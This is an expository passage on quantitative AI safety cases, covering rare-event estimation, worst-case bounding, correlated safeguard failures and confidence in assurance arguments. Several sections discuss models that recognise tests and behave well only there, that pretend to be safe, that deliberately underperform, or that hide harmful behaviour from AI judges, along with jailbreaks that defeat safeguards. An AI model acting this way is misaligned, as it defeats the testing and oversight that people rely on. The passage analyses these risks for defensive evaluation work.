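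In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton compared this approach with importance sampling on three small language models and eight kinds of random text. For each combination, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often the model predicted particular words or word fragments next. They then selected outputs with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 billion, and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model to estimate those probabilities.

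Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods searched for inputs that would produce the rare output. Activation extrapolation instead ran ordinary inputs, recorded the model's internal activations and estimated how often these would reach the levels needed for that output. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. Wu and Hilton still see a case for activation extrapolation, because inputs that produce some outputs are practically impossible to find by search, even when the probability of those outputs is easy to calculate.

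*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a different scoring rule. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros using the known true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

An unbiased method can still fail in this way. If only one run in 100 finds the failure, 99 runs return an estimate of zero and one returns about 100 times the true probability. The average is right, but a developer who runs the method once will almost always get zero. A safety case should treat a zero from such a search as a sign that the search didn't find the event, and should not claim that the event's probability is negligible.

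Wu and Hilton's main activation method tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's method gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. It generally did better when the scoring rule penalized errors in both directions about equally, while Wu and Hilton's did better when the rule penalized underestimates much more heavily. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates. But its tendency to overestimate in three small models doesn't guarantee that it will give an upper bound in a large one.

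*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), also from the Alignment Research Center, describes a way to estimate a network's expected output without running any inputs through it. The method starts with a mathematical summary of the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes that summary. For some computing budgets, its squared error was over 100 times smaller than that of sampling, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer.

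But those networks were untrained, with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Training gives a network much more complicated structure, and nobody can describe the inputs to a public chatbot with a formula. For now, the result is evidence that estimation without sampling is possible in principle, but a developer could not use it to support a claim about a deployed model.

### Why a few disasters cannot reveal the size of the worst

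Even a good bound on how often failures happen doesn't limit how much harm each one does. For some kinds of disaster, analysts describe severity with a power law, which gives very large events a small but not negligible probability. If the smallest incident in the data kills 10 people, the chance that an incident kills at least x people is (10/x)^α. The larger the exponent α, the faster this chance falls as x grows.

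When α is above 1, the average number of deaths per incident is 10α/(α − 1). When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because the rare enormous events contribute more than any finite total. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the last column below cuts the distribution off at 8 billion.

| Exponent α | Average deaths per incident, no limit | Average deaths per incident, limit of 8 billion |
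|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.1 | 110 | 96 |
| 1.0 | Infinite | 205 |
| 0.8 | Infinite | About 2,400 |

The limit makes every average finite, but the figures still differ by a factor of 80. An analyst therefore needs a precise estimate of the exponent α, which a short record of incidents can't provide. The standard error of the usual estimate is about α divided by the square root of the number of incidents. With 20 incidents and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% range runs from about 0.6 to 1.6. As the exponent rises across that range, the chance that an incident kills at least 1,000 people falls from 1 in 16 to 1 in 1,600. Narrowing the range to within 0.1 of the estimate would take about 465 incidents.

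The average of past losses is no more reliable. With an exponent of 1 and the limit of 8 billion, about 44% of expected deaths come from incidents that kill more than a million people, but only 1 incident in 100,000 is that large. A record of 20 incidents will almost certainly include none that large, so its average will usually be too low. Without a record of AI catastrophes, an analyst would have to take an exponent from another kind of disaster and argue that it applies.

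### What breaks the bounds

Every bound above applies only to inputs like those in the tests. Suppose a developer has three million clean trials, but 1% of real use is of a kind the tests left out. The trials support a bound of one in a million for the other 99%. They provide no evidence about the remaining 1%, so by themselves they can't rule out an overall failure rate of almost 1%.

Small differences in wording can matter as much as new kinds of use. Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They then had another model rephrase the question in 25 ways, without trying to trick Phi-4. The estimate for the worst version was 19%, about 200,000 times higher than a tester would have estimated from the original wording alone.

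A failure rate averaged over ordinary users doesn't measure the risk from attackers, who choose their inputs and can repeat a prompt until it works. The Alignment Research Center suggests estimating the chance that a given red team, a group hired to attack the system, would succeed, even if it has not yet done so. This estimate is more useful for a safety case, but it applies only to attackers who search the way that team does, and real attackers may have more time or better tools.

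A model that recognizes tests can defeat all of these methods. Let r be the share of tests the model recognizes, and assume it always behaves well in those. Only the remaining (1 − r)n trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the bound becomes 3/((1 − r)n). With three million clean trials, a model that recognizes 90% of tests has a bound of 1 in 100,000. If it recognizes 99.9%, the bound is 1 in 1,000, and if it recognizes all of them, there is no bound.

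The developer doesn't know r. A model may mention in its written reasoning that it seems to be in a test, but it could also notice this without mentioning it, so counting the mentions may understate r. Extrapolation has the same problem, since the scores and activations it starts from also come from tests.

The Alignment Research Center hopes that estimating very small probabilities could help detect a model that only pretends to be safe. Such a model will occasionally mistake a test for real use. Even if it does so too rarely for testers to see, its probability of catastrophic behavior during tests should be far higher than that of a model with no harmful intentions, so a rough estimate could expose it. Wu and Hilton suggest applying such methods to a range of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might see in deployment. Neither proposal has yet worked on a large language model.

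A clean result also depends on how reliably the person or system checking the outputs detects failures. If the checker catches only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Angell and colleagues used another AI model as the judge, and they warn that such judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could hide harmful behavior from them. Catastrophic actions are even harder to check for, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it doesn't know how to build a reliable detector for them.

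Finally, trials are often not fully independent, which weakens the bound. Three million tests might consist of 3,000 scenarios with 1,000 small variations of each. If all the variations of a scenario succeed or fail together, the developer effectively has 3,000 trials, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. If outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of only 0.1, a standard correction from survey statistics gives about 30,000 effective trials and a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000.

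Failures in deployment can be correlated too, since millions of people may use copies of the same model. An average of 1,000 failures a day could mean 1,000 every day, or none for 999 days and then a million at once. The failure rate per use is the same either way, but a hospital network or power grid that could handle 1,000 failures a day might not withstand a million at once.

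## Bounding what the evidence leaves open with worst-case assumptions

Tests can bound the probability of some steps toward a catastrophe but leave others almost unconstrained. In a bounding analysis, the analyst breaks the path to harm into factors, keeps an estimate where evidence supports one, and sets every other factor to the worst value the evidence allows. The result will usually overstate the risk, but the analyst doesn't have to guess at the unknown factors.

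### Setting factors to their worst values

Suppose a developer is worried that criminals will use its model for a certain kind of attack. In this invented example, 20 groups make a serious attempt each year. The model is capable of giving the help they need in 10% of attempts, its safeguards fail to block that help 2% of the time, and a group that gets the help causes the harm 5% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives the expected number of successful attacks per year:

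| Factors set to 1 | Calculation | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Model can help | 20 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Harm follows | 20 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 1 | 0.04 |
| Safeguards fail | 20 × 0.10 × 1 × 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Model can help, harm follows | 20 × 1 × 0.02 × 1 | 0.4 |
| Model can help, safeguards fail | 20 × 1 × 1 × 0.05 | 1 |
| All three | 20 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 20 |

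The probability of at least one attack is never higher than the expected number of attacks, even if the attempts influence one another. Once the expected number reaches 1, this bound no longer limits the probability.

Setting a factor to 1 raises the risk estimate most when the factor's own estimate was smallest. In this example, the safeguards cut the risk 50-fold, so the developer needs its best evidence for them. Unlike these factors, the number of attempts has no natural maximum, so someone has to defend a ceiling. If 2,000 groups might try instead of 20, every figure in the table rises a hundredfold.

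Each probability has to apply to the cases that got past the earlier steps. If the model can only help skilled groups, for instance, the 2% has to be the failure rate against skilled groups. The product is an upper bound only if the figures the analyst kept are also upper bounds. If the 2% is a best estimate, setting the other factors to 1 makes the result more conservative, but the true risk could still be higher.

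### Cases that give no credit to safeguards

An inability argument sets the safeguard factor to 1. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the developer argues that the model could not provide dangerous help "even absent any safeguards". Buhl and colleagues describe a version in which the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This version also sets the probability of harmful intent to 1.

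The whole argument then depends on the model's capability. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest routes to serious harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The tests also have to bring out everything the model can do. To match sophisticated attackers, testers may need to give the model tools, fine-tune it on relevant examples, and keep improving the setup until more effort barely improves the results.

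Even then, the model may be more capable than the tests show. Goemans and colleagues point out that a government may have a private database of software vulnerabilities to train the model on. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly on, and testing skills separately can miss what the model can do by combining them. The model might also underperform on purpose. To account for the unknown gains, they propose a safety margin in the capability threshold.

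Refusals can distort these tests too. If a model declines to write an exploit, testers learn little about whether it could have written one. Developers can avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" version trained to answer every request. This covers the worst case for refusals, since it assumes they always fail, but not the worst case for capability, because attackers with better tools might get more out of the same model.

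Inability arguments stop working once a model has the dangerous capability, and the developer then has to show that the safeguards are good enough. For example, OpenAI could not use an inability argument for the cyber risk from Astra after rating the model Critical.

### Measuring how much safeguards slow attackers

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through this situation for a hypothetical assistant. They consider novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and assume that causing large-scale harm takes a novice at least two weeks. The developer's calculation has four steps:

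1. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, how long novices will persist, how likely they are to succeed without AI after a given time, and the damage from a success.
2. With the help of capability tests, the experts estimate the chance of success for novices who have a helpful-only version of the assistant.
3. A paid red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests despite the safeguards. The developer adds the time this takes to the time a novice would need with the helpful-only version.
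4. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk without AI. The difference is the "uplift".

The risk in each scenario is a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long novices persist.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that novices make 30 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success if the novice persists long enough. With the helpful-only version, an attempt takes 60 days, and 40% of novices last that long, so the expected number of successes is 30 × 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.12 a year. If evading the safeguards adds 120 days and only 5% of novices last the full 180 days, the expected number falls to 0.015 a year. Subtracting the 0.005 successes a year that would happen without AI leaves an uplift of 0.01 a year.

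Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make them all conservative. Whether a particular choice is conservative depends on the details:

| Choice | Is it conservative? |
|---|---|
| Red teamers are more skilled than novices and can tackle the requests in any order | Yes, if they have good reason to keep trying |
| Red teamers can submit wrong answers without a penalty | Yes, because a novice who acted on a wrong answer would lose time |
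| The number of attempts stays fixed | No, if the assistant or a published jailbreak leads more people to try |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | No, if it also makes a successful attack more damaging |
| In tests, the developer fixes jailbreaks after three successful requests or 24 hours, but in deployment only every 24 hours | Only if novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day |
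| Experts choose a high figure for the risk without AI | No, because the developer subtracts it |

The last choice is easy to get wrong. If the experts doubled the 0.005 in the example to be cautious, they would halve the estimated uplift. A cautious developer should subtract a low figure, or subtract nothing and attribute the whole risk to the assistant.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, so a developer that can repair or restrict the assistant within one month stays below the limit. This assumes that novices need months to cause harm and that the jailbreak doesn't attract more novices. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if an attack took only a few days.

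### When safeguards fail together

Developers often use several layers of protection, such as refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers. Suppose each of three layers fails on 1% of dangerous requests. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000,000. But if the same 1% of requests get past every layer, the probability is 1 in 100, the same as with a single layer.

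The Fréchet bounds, which bear the name of the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the full range when nothing is known about dependence. For n layers with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability that all of them fail is

- at least p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or zero if that is negative
- at most the smallest of p₁ to pₙ.

For the three layers, the range is 0 to 0.01. The developer cannot claim an upper bound below 0.01 without evidence about how the layers fail together.

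Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest that several different models checking for malicious inputs could provide independent protection. Their independence needs evidence, because models with similar training may have similar blind spots, and attackers look for inputs that get past all of them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that most current risk models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified". Checking the assumption is laborious, because a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45.

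The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers use for backup equipment, offers a middle course. It assumes that a share β of each layer's failures comes from a common cause that defeats all the layers at once, while the rest are independent. If each layer fails with probability p, three layers fail together with a probability of about βp + ((1 − β)p)³:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that all three layers fail |
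|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

If 1% of failures have a common cause, the combined failure becomes about 100 times as likely. If that share, β, is 10%, adding more layers of the same kind would barely help, because the common cause would defeat them too.

Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from failure records. AI developers have few such records, but they can test for dependence by collecting requests that defeat one layer and running them against the others. Suppose 200 requests get past the first filter and none gets past both remaining layers. By the rule for clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance that both also fail is about 3/200, or 1.5%. Multiplying by the first filter's 1% failure rate gives 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700. That is much lower than 1 in 100, but it applies only if the 200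 requests resemble the ones real attackers would find.

Dependence matters far less when every part of an argument has to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a seven-component fragment of Goemans and colleagues' cyber case. Reaching 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. If the components are independent, the combined confidence is 0.993⁷, or 95.2%. Whatever the dependence, the seven doubts of 0.7% add up to at most 4.9%, so the combined confidence is at least 95.1%. Reviewers should therefore examine dependence most closely where a case multiplies small failure probabilities.

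### Inputs known only as ranges

Often an expert can give a range for an input but has no basis for saying which values in it are more likely. A common shortcut is to treat every value as equally likely. Suppose three independent factors each lie somewhere between 0 and 10%. Their product could be as high as 0.001, but this shortcut gives only about a 3% chance that it exceeds half of that. The reassuring result comes mostly from the assumptions of equal likelihood and independence, for which the expert gave no evidence.

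Probability boxes, or p-boxes, which the risk analyst Scott Ferson helped develop, avoid this. A p-box consists of two curves that give the lowest and highest probability that a quantity is at or below each value. The true curve can lie anywhere between them. Analysts can carry both curves through a calculation, using the Fréchet bounds wherever they don't know how inputs depend on one another.

In the novice example, experts might agree only that between 1% and 10% of novices would persist for 180 days. The expected number of successes with the safeguarded assistant would then be between 0.003 and 0.03 a year, and a developer who wants an upper bound has to use 0.03. The width of this range also shows how far the estimate could move with better data on persistence. But a p-box can't correct for overconfident experts. If the true share is 20%, it lies outside the box and the upper bound is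 too low.

### A bound for each action

A safety case usually covers a whole deployment, but an AI system could also check the risk of each action before taking it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. The system weights each theory by its initial plausibility and how well it fits the data. It then rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a probability of harm.

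To decide which theories are plausible enough, the system ranks them by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a share α of the total weight of that theory and those above it. An invented example with three theories shows the effect:

| Theory | Current weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 50% |

The weighted average chance of harm is about 3%. If α is 0.1, the system drops theory C and the highest remaining prediction is 2%. If α is 0.01, it keeps theory C and the highest prediction is 50%.

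Bengio and colleagues prove that the true chance of harm stays at or below this figure with probability at least 1 − δ, provided α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true theory. If the three theories started with equal weights and δ is 5%, α has to be below about 0.017. The guarantee therefore covers the 50% figure but not the 2% figure, which used an α of 0.1 and is lower even than the average. Another formula in the paper is easier to compute but gives a bound of 150% here, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

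Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten options and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. With α close to zero, the safety check blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. They list excessive caution as an open problem. The limit on the chance of harm from each action also has to be strict, since a 10% chance per action becomes a 93% chance over 25 actions.

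The proof assumes that the true theory is among those under consideration. If every theory leaves out the same danger, even the most cautious one can underestimate the risk.

### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a wider family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it won't. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model.

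Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules, and that accurate data about starting conditions would be very hard to get. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

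Part of this dispute is about what the guarantee claims. In a reply to Dickson, the forum user Agustin_Martinez_Suñe points out that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can itself allow some probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give three further replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

- The world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, that is about 90%.
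- An AI system that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself show that accurate world models are possible.
- Every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The third reply is right, and it is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them true. The other two replies leave important gaps. Nobody has a reliable way to measure ε for an open-ended system, and 90% would be far too low when the possible outcome is a catastrophe. An AI system's understanding of the world might also be accurate but not in a form that people can check.

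Human behavior is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model specify a set of things people might do, and that the verifier check the system against all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could do this for human psychology. Few useful systems would pass if the set included people who do whatever a manipulative system suggests, but without those people the guarantee wouldn't cover manipulation.

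### Telling a useful bound from an empty one

An honest worst-case probability is often close to 1, because a developer who knows little about attackers, safeguards or the consequences of an attack can't rule out much. A bound of 1 is true of any system, so it doesn't show whether this one is safe or dangerous. Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and placing needless burdens on companies.

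A bound is useful for a decision if it falls below the acceptance threshold. Suppose the threshold in the first example is 0.05 attacks a year, and the figures the developer keeps are sound upper bounds. The case still passes if the developer sets either the model's capability or the chance of harm to 1, but not both. It fails if the developer sets the safeguard factor to 1. The developer can assume the worst about one of the first two factors and concentrate on proving that the safeguards work. If the threshold were 0.0001 attacks a year, the case would fail even with the original estimates, and worst-case values could only raise the result.

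Reviewers can also apply the same calculation to an older model that everyone accepts is far less capable. If the bound comes out the same, the evidence about the new model did not affect it. If a bound looks surprisingly low, reviewers need to raise each factor in turn to see which one keeps the total down. If only an expert's opinion supports that factor, the same is true of the bound.

The list of scenarios can be the weakest part of a safety case even if every figure in it is conservative. If a safety case bounds the risk from phishing and from stolen passwords at 1 in 1,000 each, their total is at most 1 in 500, but an unlisted attack could be more likely than both. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that, for this reason, many current methods may effectively give lower bounds on total risk. To claim an upper bound for the whole system, the developer has to add an allowance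 for the missing scenarios, which can't be derived from the calculations for the listed ones.

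## Allowing for the chance that the model or the argument is wrong

A safety case that uses worst-case inputs can still be wrong if its reasoning contains a mistake, such as a missing scenario or a false assumption about how a model behaves. An analyst can allow for this by estimating how likely such a mistake is and how dangerous the system would be if there were one.

### The risk from a flawed argument

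Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, the argument looks solid and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possible flaw therefore adds 1 in 1,000,000 to the risk, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. The table applies the same allowance to other claims:

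| Risk if the argument is sound | Overall risk | Share due to a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Zero | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% |

Once the calculated risk is below about one in a million, lowering it further hardly changes the overall risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example. In a talk, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^−40. With the table's allowance for error in the model or argument, the overall risk would still be one in a million.

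Extra uncertainty tends to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. For the same reason, it would tend to lower an estimate that a catastrophe was 99.9999999% certain. A moderate probability could just as well go down as up.

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.
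- **Model:** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, not the 4 to 8 they had predicted.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculations are all free of error. An independent team can find calculation errors by redoing the calculations. A safety case for AI is more exposed to errors of theory, because there is no established theory of how training shapes a model's goals. Touzet and colleagues expect this lack of knowledge to persist under current training methods.

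### How often careful arguments fail

To estimate roughly how often published arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 1 paper in 16,000. Under one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Simple mistakes are even more common. Hospital studies found wrong doses in about 1 to 2% of cases, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of statistical results.

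These rates include many errors that would not change a conclusion, so an analyst can't use them directly as the chance that a safety case fails. But they make it hard to defend an estimate of that chance much below 1 in 1,000 when the argument is long and few outsiders have checked it.

A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists estimated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a particle that could destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom found a serious flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark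 and Bostrom still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. An analyst therefore has to estimate both how likely the argument is to fail and how dangerous the system would be in that case.

### Stated risks and actual accidents

The Space Shuttle is a rare case where stated risks can be compared with a long record of use. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

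If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 1 in 1.1 million. With the engineers' figure, it would have been about 39%. The Shuttle changed between flights, and two accidents are too few to establish the exact rate, but they are enough to discredit the managers' figure.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on. They were worried about how the rubber seals in its boosters would behave in cold weather. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) blame the decision to launch partly on managers' reliance on numbers that understated how much was unknown.

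Reactor accidents are harder to interpret. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark for the total frequency of core damage. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so that rate implies about two damaged cores. The best-known accidents damaged five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

| How to count | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at the benchmark rate |
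|---|---|---|
| Five damaged cores | 1 in 4,000 | About 5% |
| Three accidents, with Fukushima as one | About 1 in 6,700 | About 32% |

The 5% figure depends on the cores having failed independently, which they clearly did not at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled all three. Counting partial meltdowns at early plants, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan, would raise the observed rate, and excluding Chernobyl because of its unusual design would lower it. The benchmark is also American, and most of these reactors were elsewhere. The record is therefore compatible with a true rate near the benchmark or several times higher.

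Neither record gives a failure rate for AI safety cases. The Shuttle figures are also not a fair sample of official estimates, because people remember them for being so wrong.

### What 99% confidence supports

Engineers sometimes allow for doubt by claiming less than they believe. In the early 1990s, British regulators had to decide whether to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which relied partly on software for safe shutdown. The plant's designers had required the software to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts disagreed about whether the evidence showed that it would. A wider review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant had a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted that figure.

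Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall the reasoning at one stage. The experts were reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000, so they felt able to treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. To test whether this is valid, Bishop and colleagues considered an expert who is willing to make only one statement, that the failure probability is at most y with confidence 1 − x. Their derivation has three steps:

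1. Within the range the expert is confident about, assume the worst value, y. This has probability 1 − x.
2. In the remaining cases, assume the worst possible value, which is certain failure. This has probability x.
3. Take the mean: (1 − x)y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

The mean is the expert's probability that the system will fail the next time someone needs it, and the lowest figure the expert's statement supports is x + y − xy. If an expert is 99% confident that the risk is at most one in a million, x is 0.01, y is 0.000001 and the result is about 1%. It would still be 1% if y were zero. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000 with a bound of 1 in 10,000, the expert needs 99.91% confidence in that bound, which is far more than "reasonably confident".

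This is the model-error formula with P(X | not A) set to 1. A developer can do better by showing that the risk would be limited even if the main argument failed. If the failure probability in that case is at most c, the result becomes

(1 − x)y + xc.

For the same expert, the effect of this cap is large:

| Cap on the risk if the main argument is wrong (c) | Overall risk the case supports |
|---|---|
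| None | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500,000 |

Suppose a developer is 99% confident that its model has no harmful goals. It could support a cap by running the model in an isolated environment and having a red team imitate a model with such goals. If the results show that even a model with harmful goals would have at most a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, the developer can claim the second row. The evidence for the cap has to hold in the cases where the main argument fails. If both depend on the same tests of what the model can do, one flawed test could invalidate both.

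The cap can be wrong too. If there is a 1% chance that it doesn't hold when the developer needs it, and nothing else limits the risk, the overall figure rises from about 1 in 9,900 to about 1 in 5,000. That is still 50 times lower than the figure without a cap. In this example, reducing y further would barely lower the overall figure.

### Assessing confidence in an AI safety case

To use these formulas, a reviewer needs a figure for x, the doubt about the whole argument. Barrett and colleagues tried to get one with Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method. Its users build a logically complete case, have critics look for defeaters, and then assess the doubts that remain. Barrett and colleagues recommend using critics inside the company who did not write the case, followed by outside reviewers, to counter the case writers' bias toward finding the system safe.

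They then assigned a probability to each of the lowest claims and combined these to get probabilities for the higher ones. Part of their cyber example is a claim that the company can take an AI system offline within seven days of a new type of attack. The company has to detect the attack within one day, revise its safety case within five more, and remove the system within one more. The illustrative confidence levels for these steps were 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying them gives 22% for the whole sequence. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%, and gives 0% here because the doubts total more than 100%.

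The difficulty remains even when confidence in each claim is much higher. A case with 100 independent claims, each with 99.9% confidence, has about 90% confidence overall. Without a cap, the worst-case formula could not support a risk figure below about 10%, however small the risk stated in the top claim.

This arithmetic can penalize thorough work. If a developer states an assumption that everyone else leaves out, its case gains a claim and its calculated confidence falls, although the actual risk is the same. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew their general recommendation of both methods, because the results were always very low and barely reflected how the argument worked. They now choose the calculation according to the relationship between the claims:

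- **Steps that depend on one another:** Multiply the confidence in each step, assuming the earlier ones succeeded. This still gives 22% for Barrett and colleagues' example.
- **Different situations, only one of which will arise:** Take an average weighted by the risk in each. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and confidence of 90%, 95% and 80%, the result is 90.5%.
- **Separate arguments for the same claim:** Multiply the doubts, provided that the arguments fail independently.

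### When a second argument helps

Adding a second argument can reduce doubt much faster than improving the first. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. As with layers of safeguards, a shared mistake removes most of this benefit. If a possible shared mistake accounts for a tenth of each argument's 1%, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 1 in 900.

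The later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider is a good example of combining arguments. According to Ord and colleagues, the first argument, based on several physical theories, was that any black hole would quickly evaporate. The second was that a black hole that did not evaporate would probably keep its electric charge. If it did, the black holes that cosmic rays produce would already have done visible damage. The last was a calculation that stable, neutral black holes would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers cases where the earlier ones fail, and the arguments draw on different kinds of evidence.

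Separate arguments for an AI system's safety often share assumptions. A developer might argue that its model can't carry out an attack, and separately that its safeguards would stop one. If the model deliberately underperforms in tests, both arguments could look stronger than they are. A reviewer should write down the assumptions behind each argument and look for any that appear in both.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how much assuming independence can matter. With 49% confidence in each of two arguments, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence for the pair, but without independence the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. In another example, testing supports a claim with 95% confidence and an automated check of the code supports it with 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the arguments are independent,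 which gives 89.5%.

That last step lowers the figure too much, since it makes the two arguments together weaker than testing alone. If independence fails, the developer still has the 95% from testing. Weighting the two cases gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

### Can anyone measure confidence?

Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) reviews twelve ways of calculating confidence and gives examples in which nine of them produce implausible results. Some hide missing or unfavorable evidence, and others give different results depending on how the analyst divides up the hazards.

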